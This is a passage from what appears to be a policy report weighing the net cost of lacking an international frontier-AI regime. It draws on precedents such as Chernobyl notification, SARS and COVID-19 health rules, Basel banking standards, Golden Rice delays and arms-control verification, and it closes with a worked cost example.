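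Sweden could have done little with that day. The institute never considered iodine tablets necessary. Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout* explains that its main measure was to keep cows indoors where the grass was contaminated, and that most dairy cows were still in their sheds at the end of April. The last grazing restrictions ended on 25 June. Radioactive iodine in dairy milk peaked at about a tenth of the permitted level. The institute very tentatively estimated the total dose to the Swedish population at 10,000 person-sieverts, which implies about 500 deaths over several decades at the conventional rate of one fatal cancer per 20 person-sieverts. But most of the dose came from material that settled on the ground and entered food, and a warning could not have stopped that.

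The lost days mattered more in Poland. Tablets of ordinary iodine keep the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine if people take them in time. According to *Radiation exposure and thyroid cancer*, they block more than 98% of uptake when taken several hours before exposure, 90% at the time of exposure and 50% six hours later. The Polish government began handing them out three days after the explosion and eventually reached 95% of children. *Managing Terrorism or Accidental Nuclear Errors, Preparing for Iodine-131 Emergencies* reports that people who received them within the first 24 hours of the campaign had a thyroid dose nearly 40% lower than projected. An immediate Soviet warning could therefore have removed at most about another 58% of the projected dose. Polish doses were far below those near the reactor, so even this loss was small compared with the disaster as a whole.

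Most of the harm occurred inside the Soviet Union. *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, attributes the accident to a flawed reactor design and serious mistakes by the operators. At low power, the reaction sped up as the cooling water boiled, and inserting the control rods could briefly make this worse. A duty to warn other states would not have fixed the design or prevented the mistakes. The association also cites a UN committee's finding of about 5,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal. Many of the patients had drunk contaminated milk as children, so a prompt warning from their own government would have helped them a great deal. Soviet officials did not begin to evacuate Pripyat, the town beside the plant, until about 36 hours after the explosion. A treaty on warning other states would have helped Soviet citizens only indirectly, by making the accident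 harder to hide at home.

Secrecy complicates the analysis because it contributed to both the accident and the late warning. The Sakharov Foundation's *Chernobyl* notes that the organisations behind Soviet nuclear weapons also developed this type of reactor and brought the same secrecy to it. A reactor of the same design had partly melted near Leningrad in 1975, and tests in Lithuania had revealed the control-rod problem in 1983, but Chernobyl's operators did not know what either had shown. A duty to share near misses might have prevented the explosion, though such a secretive government might not have obeyed it.

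Governments moved quickly after the accident. The IAEA's board called for a treaty on 21 May, and by mid-August experts from 62 countries had drafted two, one on notification and one on emergency assistance, according to the IAEA. Member states adopted both on 26 September, five months to the day after the explosion, and the notification convention came into force on 27 October. The drafters could draw on the 1985 guidelines. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* applies to releases that could be "of radiological safety significance" to another state, the same test the guidelines used.

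The convention was also a compromise. The conference rejected several countries' attempts to strengthen it, and the agency's head, Hans Blix, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The convention contains no penalties, and the state that has the accident judges whether it is significant enough to report. In autumn 2017, instruments across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, at levels too low to endanger health, and no country reported a release. In 2019, Olivier Masson and colleagues traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex, but Russia denied responsibility.

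Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments agreed on rules to address late warnings to other countries, which had caused a minor part of the harm. They took eight years, until 1994, to adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which addresses the reactor safety conditions that caused most of the harm. The convention relies on countries reviewing one another's reports.

### SARS and COVID-19

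When SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, the International Health Regulations required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China told the World Health Organization (WHO) about the outbreak on 11 February 2003, 87 days after the first known patient fell ill. Provincial investigators had described the new disease in a report by 23 January, so with a duty to notify, the WHO could have learned of it about 19 days earlier. The content of the warning also mattered, because China said the outbreak was under control. Ten days later, a doctor from the region who had SARS stayed at a Hong Kong hotel and infected guests who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

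SARS killed 774 people before health workers contained it in July 2003. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) cites an estimate of $60 billion in economic losses. Much of that came from people avoiding travel and public places, and many would have done the same after an earlier warning. China's late reporting of the outbreak could have caused the whole loss only if prompt reporting would have ended the outbreak inside China.

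WHO's members had been revising the International Health Regulations for years when SARS pushed them to finish quickly. The new version, adopted in 2005, covers any health event that might become an international emergency. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify WHO.

These rules were in force when COVID-19 appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan. The Independent Panel, which reviewed the international response, reconstructed the first three months from documents and interviews. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from an email from Taiwan's disease-control agency, an alert on a disease-monitoring website, and a public bulletin from Wuhan that WHO's China office noticed. None of these was a formal notification from the Chinese government.

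| Delay | Dates in 2019–20 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan's urgent notices to hospitals, until WHO's alert to all governments | 30 December to 5 January | 6 |
| First nearly complete genetic sequence, until a sequence became public | 2 to 11 January | 9 |
| Outbreak probably met the criteria for an international emergency, until WHO declared one | 22 to 30 January | 8 |
| Declaration of an emergency, until WHO called the outbreak a pandemic | 30 January to 11 March | 41 |

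The longest delay came after WHO issued the highest alert the regulations allow, on 30 January 2020. WHO knew of 98 cases in 18 countries outside China by then, and its advisers thought strong measures could still stop the virus, but most governments waited. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and suggested that governments had underestimated the threat and thought waiting would cost less than acting. A faster reporting rule would not have changed their decision.

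The revised regulations may even have slowed WHO down. The panel calls them "a conservative instrument" that restricts rapid action, with confidentiality and verification requirements that WHO's head must meet before declaring an emergency. During SARS, WHO had issued global alerts and travel advice without these formal steps. The containment of SARS under weaker rules doesn't show that such rules work better, because the two diseases spread differently. People with SARS mostly infected others once they were seriously ill, which made them easier to isolate, whereas COVID-19 often spread before symptoms appeared.

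Countries that received the same warning had very different results. The panel compared 28 countries and found that those that acted early did much better, particularly in Asia, where several governments had built new command structures after SARS. Published national preparedness scores did not predict performance. The United States ranked first in one of the main indexes but had one of the highest death tolls. The official worldwide death toll is more than 7 million, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19.2 to 36.3 million excess deaths. National decisions explain so much of the variation that nobody can say what share of these deaths better international rules would have prevented.

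### What unequal access to vaccines cost

In October 2020, before mass vaccination began, Marco Hafner and colleagues at RAND Europe estimated the economic cost of one failure of coordination, the unequal distribution of COVID-19 vaccines. They used a model of trade between countries and assumed that businesses that depend on close contact, such as restaurants and transport, would recover only where people had vaccines. If the countries that developed vaccines kept them, the world would lose up to $1.2 trillion a year. If only the poorest countries went without, it would lose between $60 billion and $340 billion a year. Rich countries could lose up to $119 billion a year in that case, while supplying the vaccines would cost about $25 billion.

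Cem Çakmaklı and colleagues estimated much larger losses in a 2021 study that the International Chamber of Commerce supported. They combined a model of infection with data on supply chains linking 35 industries in 65 countries. In their worst case, in which rich countries vaccinated everybody early in 2021 and poorer countries got no vaccines that year, the world lost up to $9.2 trillion, about a tenth of its annual output. Nearly half of that fell on rich countries, which depended on poorer ones for parts and customers. The loss was $1.8–3.8 trillion if poorer countries gradually vaccinated half their people by the end of the year.

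The second scenario was closer to what happened, since China and India alone gave more than 4 billion doses by the end of 2021. Both studies also assumed that vaccinated countries would largely stop the virus from spreading, which proved too optimistic once later variants emerged. Both measure losses against complete access to vaccines, an ideal that was not achievable. COVAX, a voluntary scheme for sharing vaccines, already existed, but rich countries had bought much of the early supply. A binding rule would have met the same pressure. By April 2020, 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies or medicines.

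Using a more modest comparison, Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021. That is 2–3% of the estimated excess deaths. A rule for sharing doses with that target could have saved at most that many people by then, because some countries had doses but lacked the staff or public trust to use them.

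Reforms since then have been limited. In 2024, WHO's members amended the health regulations to add a higher alert level, called a "pandemic emergency". In 2025, they adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but Wilkinson and colleagues point out that its guidance on sharing vaccines and financing preparedness is missing or not binding.

### From Herstatt to the financial crisis

In 1974 no worldwide body coordinated the supervision of banks that operated across borders, although supervisors from six European countries had been meeting informally since 1972. Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, speculated heavily on exchange rates. The Basel Committee's *Bank Failures in Mature Economies* (2004) reports that a special audit in March 1974 found currency positions of DM 2 billion, 80 times the bank's limit. German supervisors closed the bank on the afternoon of 26 June. Some of its trading partners had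 already paid it marks in Frankfurt and were waiting for dollars in New York, where it was still morning. The dollars did not arrive, and over the next three days payments through New York's main clearing system fell by an estimated 60%.

Only the interrupted payments and the panic they caused resulted from a lack of coordination between countries. Herstatt owed DM 2.2 billion and had assets of about DM 1 billion, a shortfall caused by its own bets and lax supervision in Germany. The German authorities could have prevented much of the international disruption on their own by closing the bank after business had ended in New York.

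At the end of 1974, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten leading economies set up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. It first agreed which country should supervise a bank's foreign branches. In 1988 it set minimum capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses, at 8% of assets weighted by risk. The committee has no legal power, so its members write its standards into their own laws. These measures did not solve the problem exposed by Herstatt's failure, that a bank could pay its side of a currency trade and never receive the other. That took until 2002, when CLS, an institution owned by large banks, began to settle both sides of a trade together.

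By 2007 the Basel rules covered all the main banking centres, but they did not prevent the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, received permission on 29 June 2007 to calculate its capital under a new version of the rules. This lowered the amount of capital it needed, and a few weeks later the bank announced a 30% increase in its dividend. On 14 September, customers queued in the streets to withdraw their savings. Northern Rock had relied on short-term loans from financial markets. Those loans became scarce in August, and the Basel rules did not require banks to hold a minimum amount of cash and easily sold assets.

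The rules also encouraged some of the risk-taking. A bank with $1 billion of company loans normally needed $80 million of capital. In many countries, it needed none if it moved the loans to a separate vehicle and guaranteed that vehicle's debts for less than a year, although it would still bear most of the losses. The economists Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez found that banks had put $1.3 trillion of assets into such vehicles, mainly to avoid capital requirements. Spain and Portugal required full capital for these vehicles, and their banks did not sponsor them. A national rule could therefore close this gap without changing the international standard.

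Wilkinson and colleagues put the fall in global asset values during the 2008 financial crisis at more than $2 trillion. Defects in the Basel rules explain only part of this fall, and national supervision and the American housing market were at least as important. Canada and Iceland both applied the rules, but Iceland's three largest banks collapsed and no Canadian bank failed.

After the crisis, the Basel Committee raised capital requirements and added rules on liquid assets, together known as Basel III. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks across the financial system. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries had little influence over rules that affected them. Banks have still failed under the stronger rules. Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements in March 2023, days before the Swiss government arranged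 its takeover.

### Do durable regimes need a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue from cases like these that durable regimes rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow a systemic failure. They chose three cases to show different kinds of response: the 2007–08 financial crisis, COVID-19 and WannaCry, a malicious program that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Because all three were crises, the study cannot show how often governments agree on rules without one.

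Only the financial crisis produced strong international rules. WannaCry cost an estimated $8 billion worldwide and led to reforms in Britain, where it disrupted hospitals, but to very little internationally. UN experts had agreed in 2015, two years before the attack, that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises often fail to produce good rules, so they mainly argue that a crisis is close to necessary for such rules. Testing that claim requires cases of all four kinds.

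| | International rules followed | Few or no international rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| After a crisis | Nuclear notification (1986), revised health regulations (2005), Basel III (2010) | Windscale reactor fire (1957), WannaCry (2017) |
| Without a crisis | Antarctic Treaty (1959), ban on blinding laser weapons (1995), limits on the coolants called HFCs (2016) | Human cloning |

The Windscale fire sent radioactive iodine across England and on to the European mainland, and Britain destroyed milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. The IAEA already existed, but governments did not agree on a general duty to warn until 29 years later, after Chernobyl. Chernobyl was a much bigger accident, but by then governments also had a draft to work from, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted better relations with the West.

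The treaties on Antarctica and blinding lasers show that countries can agree on rules without a crisis. But they required fairly little of the countries that signed them, since few had much to gain from Antarctic bases or weapons they had not yet deployed. The argument that a crisis is needed is more convincing for rules that require powerful states to give up a lot, as a limit on frontier AI development would.

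Crises are also common enough that many regimes would follow one by chance. If a field has a serious accident every five years on average, about 45% of randomly chosen dates will fall within three years after one. Historians tracing a treaty's origins will mention a recent accident even if negotiations were already close to agreement when it happened.

### Why the sequence does not prove the cause

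A crisis can lead to new rules even if the lack of those rules did not cause it. After a disaster, governments want to act quickly, and they tend to choose measures that are ready and that few countries oppose. The early-notification convention met both conditions, but it could not have made the Chernobyl reactor safer.

A better test is to imagine each new rule in force a year before its crisis. An early-notification convention in 1985 would have helped Polish children somewhat, if Moscow had complied. The 2005 health regulations might have brought news of SARS up to 19 days earlier. Basel III would have given Northern Rock more time by requiring it to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress. But markets stayed closed to lenders like it for much longer, so it might well have failed anyway.

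A quiet period after a reform is also weak evidence that the reform worked, since a rare catastrophe may not recur for decades even if the new rules do nothing.

The gross cost of absence includes only losses that an achievable AI regime would have prevented. If, as some argue, governments cannot agree on strong rules until a disaster forces them to, then no achievable regime would have prevented the first disaster, and its losses do not count toward this cost. Anyone who blames a future AI disaster on missing rules therefore has to argue that governments could have agreed on those rules beforehand.

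Preparation can make more rules achievable and reduce losses after the first crisis. The 1985 guidelines helped governments agree on a convention five months after Chernobyl. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting AI agreements in advance so that governments can adopt them quickly after a crisis. They also want safety institutes to have emergency powers and clear conditions for using them. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies, stating what would trigger action and what they would then do. A public authority could compare the plans and find conflicts before an emergency. The older regimes were built by learning from failure, and Mengesha argues that AI crises may leave too little time for that.

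## What an international regime would itself cost

An agreement could cause more loss than it prevented, even if governments had drafted it before a crisis. The net cost formula subtracts the regime's own cost, C. Claims about C need as much scrutiny as claims about the losses from having no regime. C does not include the cost of a delay, or of protecting a large company, if national law would have had the same effect anyway.

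### Delayed benefits

The best-known estimate of the harm that caution about a new technology can do concerns Golden Rice, which is genetically modified so that its grains contain beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

Scientists had a prototype of Golden Rice in 1999, but no country had approved it for growing when *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated India's losses from the delay. On pessimistic assumptions about how well the rice would work, it would have saved about 204,000 years of healthy life annually. Assuming farmers could have started growing it in 2002, India lost about 2 million healthy years over ten years of delay, or 1.4 million after discounting later years at 3%. At the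 low value of $500 per healthy year, the discounted loss was about $707 million.

The study's headline figure of $199 million a year is the smallest harm the Indian government could have feared from the rice if its decision to wait was rational. It does not measure the cost of the delay. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed an even chance that the fears would prove groundless, after a wait of about ten years on average. Under those assumptions, the option to wait was worth 39% of the rice's net benefit of $2.76 billion. Approving the rice at once made sense unless the feared harm exceeded the other 61%, or $1.7 billion, which is $199 million a year over a decade. On optimistic assumptions about the rice, the figure rises to $1.36 billion a year.

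Critics dispute the starting date. Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020) quotes Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who called it "silly" to say that the rice was nearly ready in 2002. In 2017 the institute developing it still had to breed it into suitable Asian varieties and show that it improved people's vitamin levels. Stone and Glover surveyed more than 115 Philippine rice farmers and concluded that most would not grow it, while many of the families at risk had no rice land. The Philippines had already halved childhood vitamin A deficiency with ordinary nutrition programmes. If the rice would not have been ready before 2010 under any rules, only two years of the delay count, and the undiscounted loss falls from 2 million healthy years to about 400,000.

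Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation had itself slowed the breeding of the rice. Regulators approve each genetic insertion separately, so breeders had to cross one approved line into local varieties instead of modifying many varieties at once. Wesseler and Zilberman also pointed out that they had studied India, where vitamin A deficiency was far from solved.

An international regime did not cause the Indian delay. Wesseler and Zilberman attribute it mainly to domestic opposition. India's rules on genetically modified organisms date from December 1989, according to ICAR, the country's agricultural research council. That was about ten years before governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol, the UN agreement on moving such organisms across borders. In the Philippines, regulators permitted commercial growing of genetically modified rice in 2021, but a national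 court revoked the permit in April 2024 because scientists disagreed about the risks, according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. The protocol may have encouraged other countries to be cautious, but nobody has quantified that effect.

The control of opioid painkillers is a closer precedent. A 1961 UN convention makes governments license opioids and report their expected needs to an international board. In 2017 a commission of the medical journal The Lancet found that low-income countries received only 0.1 of the roughly 300 tonnes of morphine or its equivalent distributed each year. The convention is only part of the cause, because rich countries under the same rules have plenty of morphine. Poverty, a lack of trained staff and national laws stricter than the convention explain much of the shortage.

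### Shared rules and shared mistakes

The Basel banking rules are stronger evidence that an international regime can do harm. They normally required a bank to hold $40 million of capital against $1 billion of home loans, but only $16 million against the same amount of top-rated securities backed by such loans if its regulator applied the lowest risk weight. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, argues that this led banks in many countries to buy the same kind of asset, so losses on American mortgages spread worldwide. In January 2007, vehicles set up by commercial banks had raised $714 billion in short-term dollar debt to hold such assets, including $412 billion raised by vehicles that non-US banks sponsored.

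Basel did not cause all of this. American regulators introduced the lowest weight for these securities in 2001, three years before the Basel Committee agreed to do the same. Banks were also alike for other reasons. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, observe that the largest banks had come to operate in the same global markets. Romano does not estimate how much milder the crisis would have been with more varied rules, and accepts that variety would not prevent every crisis.

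A shared safety test for AI could fail in a similar way. Suppose three countries each run a different test, and each test misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the misses are independent and the release stops everywhere when any one test catches the model, the model gets through only 0.8% of the time. With one shared test, it gets through 20% of the time. The countries could pool their money to build a better test, but a miss rate of 10% would still be far worse than 0.8%. In practice, separate tests would help less than this, because testers copy one another's methods and a country might release a model that another had rejected.

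Shared rules are also slow to change. The Basel Committee proposed a replacement for its 1988 capital rules in 1999 and agreed on it in 2004, and banks began using it in 2007. An eight-year revision would be far too slow for frontier AI. Romano warns that a rule can turn from useful to harmful as new financial products appear, and that revising it requires many countries to take part. National experiments can reveal mistakes sooner, but only if the common rules leave countries free to differ, as the Basel rules did when Spain and Portugal chose to be stricter about off-balance-sheet vehicles.

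A common rule may also make people feel safer than they are. One such rule let European banks treat the debt of any EU government as free of risk and hold no capital against it. VoxEU's *Sovereign subsidy zero risk weights and sovereign risk spillovers* calculates that in June 2013 this left about €750 billion of risk-weighted assets uncounted at 54 large banks. At the basic 8% requirement, they would have needed €60 billion more capital. Yet Cyprus's two largest banks had already lost about €4.5 billion, roughly a quarter of the country's annual output, when Greece restructured its debt in 2012.

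VoxEU blames EU law for departing from the Basel principles. According to European Economy, a journal on banking regulation, the Basel standard allows a zero risk weight for the debt of a bank's own government, but only EU law extended this to the debt of every member state. The cost therefore came partly from a regional regime. An AI certificate could have a similar effect if hospitals and power companies stopped doing their own checks once a model had passed an international test.

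### Inspectors, incumbents and unchecked power

An international agency is fairly cheap to run. The IAEA's regular budget is around €400 million a year, more than a third of which goes to verification. An AI inspectorate would have to pay engineers far more than nuclear inspectors earn, but even a budget several times the IAEA's would be small compared with the revenue of one leading developer. Inspection would also add a security risk, because every outsider with access to a model is another person who might leak its weights or the methods behind it.

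Compliance can favour large companies, which spread its fixed costs over more sales. Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors of Golden Rice, complained in *Lessons from the 'Humanitarian Golden Rice' project* (2010) that regulation had given a few companies a de facto monopoly on genetically modified crops, because no public institution could afford to bring one to market. Those were mostly national rules, but the EU's privacy law applied across borders. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that in the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. The websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, such as Google, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, though it persisted in advertising.

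International bodies can also exercise power over people who have no means of appeal. In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism. Governments had to freeze his assets, and he could not see the evidence or get a hearing. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that the freeze violated his rights, but the committee did not remove him from the list until October 2012. The international rule clearly caused this harm, since European governments were carrying out the committee's decision. After Kadi was listed, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such listings. This suggests that an AI body with power to block a model should have an appeals procedure from the start.

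### Could anyone verify China's compliance?

Opponents of an AI regime worry most that only one side would obey it. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, an opinion article, responds to the employees' letter that called for an international effort to pace frontier AI. It argues that a joint slowdown would slow only the United States, because AI training gives off no gases for satellites to detect and no inspector could check companies across an authoritarian country of China's size. The article adds that the experts on any supervising committee would decide subjectively how much progress to allow, and would probably set requirements that only established companies could meet.

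The article's main precedent, the Paris climate agreement, is a poor one. The United States promised to cut its emissions by 26–28% from 2005 levels by 2025, while China promised only that its emissions would peak around 2030. The promises were unequal, and neither country faced a penalty for missing its target, but neither fact is evidence of cheating. The article is also wrong to claim that China did nothing, because China reached its 2030 target for wind and solar capacity in 2024.

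The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles supports the objection much better. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States stayed in the treaty until 2019 while Russia deployed the missile. China had never joined, and the American commander in the Pacific told Congress in 2017 that the treaty would have banned more than 90% of China's land-based missiles. The treaty thus kept the United States from building weapons that two rivals built, though American missiles on ships and aircraft could serve many of the same purposes.

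One reply is that verification only has to catch cheating before it matters. Suppose an agreement halves the speed of American AI development, China secretly carries on at full speed, and American intelligence takes four months to notice. The United States would lose two months of its lead, which ChinaTalk estimated at six to seven months. If detection took more than about 13 months, the lead would be gone. The risk is therefore limited if detection is quick and the agreement lapses on evidence of cheating.

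In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model being trained. Inspectors could compare these with the developer's account to check what a data centre is running. Both governments would have to trust the equipment. The method would also work poorly for research that needs little computing power, so the objection to a limit on AI research remains strong.

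This argument is much weaker against sharing warnings or emergency plans. If Beijing fails to report an incident, Washington will not have slowed its own AI development in return. Mengesha argues that transparency alone may substantially improve coordination, without legal commitments, because governments that disagree about the odds of a disaster can still disclose how they would respond to one. To discourage empty promises, Mengesha suggests that participants post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act as planned. A government could still file a false plan, but the others would be little worse off than they are now.

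Dossier also asks whether a man with advanced cancer should have to wait for a treatment because a committee disapproves of the pace of progress. The delay might be shorter than this implies. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) accepts that even if AI speeds up discovery, how soon new drugs arrive depends largely on clinical trials, which take years. A month's delay to a new model therefore need not delay a cure by a month, whereas someone who wants to misuse the model does not have to wait for clinical trials.

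### Resilience as the alternative

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but at a speed that depends more on people and organisations than on the models. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which makes it risky to rely on keeping dangerous ones out of circulation. They want a broad set of defences that includes more than making models behave as intended, and they call resilience the most neglected. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and calls for it to be the central goal of AI policy.

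Most of this work needs no treaty. In the Medicare case, better monitoring by the Australian government could have removed more of the delay than a reporting deadline. Such defences also help against ordinary criminals and against models whose developers ignore every agreement. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that governments neglect resilience partly because restricting a few AI companies is easier to justify than changing society at large, and that if they continue to neglect it, they may be forced into restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective.

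Resilience can also weaken the case for a regime. In the earlier invented example, a regime that cost $2 billion a year prevented $3 billion of harm. If better defences halved the losses both with and without the regime, it would prevent only $1.5 billion of harm and would no longer be worth its cost.

Resilience and international coordination can support each other. A hospital can defend itself better if developers tell it how their AI agents break in, and poorer countries may need foreign money and expertise. Mengesha points out that resilience is itself a public good, since whoever pays for spare capacity gets only part of the benefit. Resilience also wouldn't be much use against a catastrophe so large that no society could recover.

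### Agreements among fewer countries

An agreement among fewer governments would avoid some of the costs of a worldwide one. A smaller group can negotiate and revise rules faster, and a mistake in its rules does not automatically spread everywhere. Hoffman and colleagues' review also found that small negotiations had better results.

Romano notes that regulators can cooperate without having the same rules. Securities regulators do this through memoranda of understanding, and more than 120 have signed one that commits them to share evidence about suspected fraud. AI safety institutes could likewise promise to share incident reports and test results while each country kept its own law.

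The main weakness of a small group is that it may not include the countries where developers work. A European and Asian group could still require foreign developers to report incidents as a condition of selling there, but it could not easily inspect a laboratory in California or Shanghai. Each additional group would also add to the cost of incompatible rules.

### A worked example

Suppose the United States, China and the EU agreed to have independent experts test every frontier model for 30 days before release. No research supplies the numbers needed to estimate the net cost of lacking this regime, so all the inputs below are assumptions.

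The cost of delay depends on how fast the value of AI to its users grows. If better models add $12 billion a year to that value, users who are always a month behind lose about $1 billion a year. Adding $0.5 billion for administration and compliance brings C to $1.5 billion. If losses without the regime are $10 billion and the regime removes 30% of them, the net cost of absence is 10 − 7 − 1.5, or $1.5 billion a year. The table changes one term at a time, and a negative result means the world is better off without the regime.

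| Term | Middle value | Least favourable to the regime | Net cost of absence | Most favourable to the regime | Net cost of absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without the regime (L₀) | $10 billion | $6 billion | $0.3 billion | $20 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Loss with the regime (L₁) | 30% below L₀ | 5% below L₀ | −$1 billion | 50% below L₀ | $3.5 billion |
| Administration and compliance (part of C) | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
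| Delay (part of C) | $1 billion | $10 billion | −$7.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $2.25 billion |

The cost of delay can reverse the sign by the largest margin. The sign reverses once better models add more than $30 billion a year to the value of AI, and the high figure in the table is based on $120 billion. That is plausible, since Anthropic's annualised revenue alone rose by $18 billion between May and July 2026, although part of that growth came from new customers rather than better models. The sign also reverses if the regime removes less than 15% of the losses, which is quite possible given the record of treaties without penalties. No value of L₀ in the assumed range reverses the sign, although most public argument is about the size of L₀.

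A duty to warn would not delay any releases. If it cost the same $0.5 billion to administer and comply with, it would break even if it prevented 5% of the losses.

These figures leave out catastrophes. Even with the highest cost of delay, the testing regime would break even if it also lowered the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.75 percentage points per decade.
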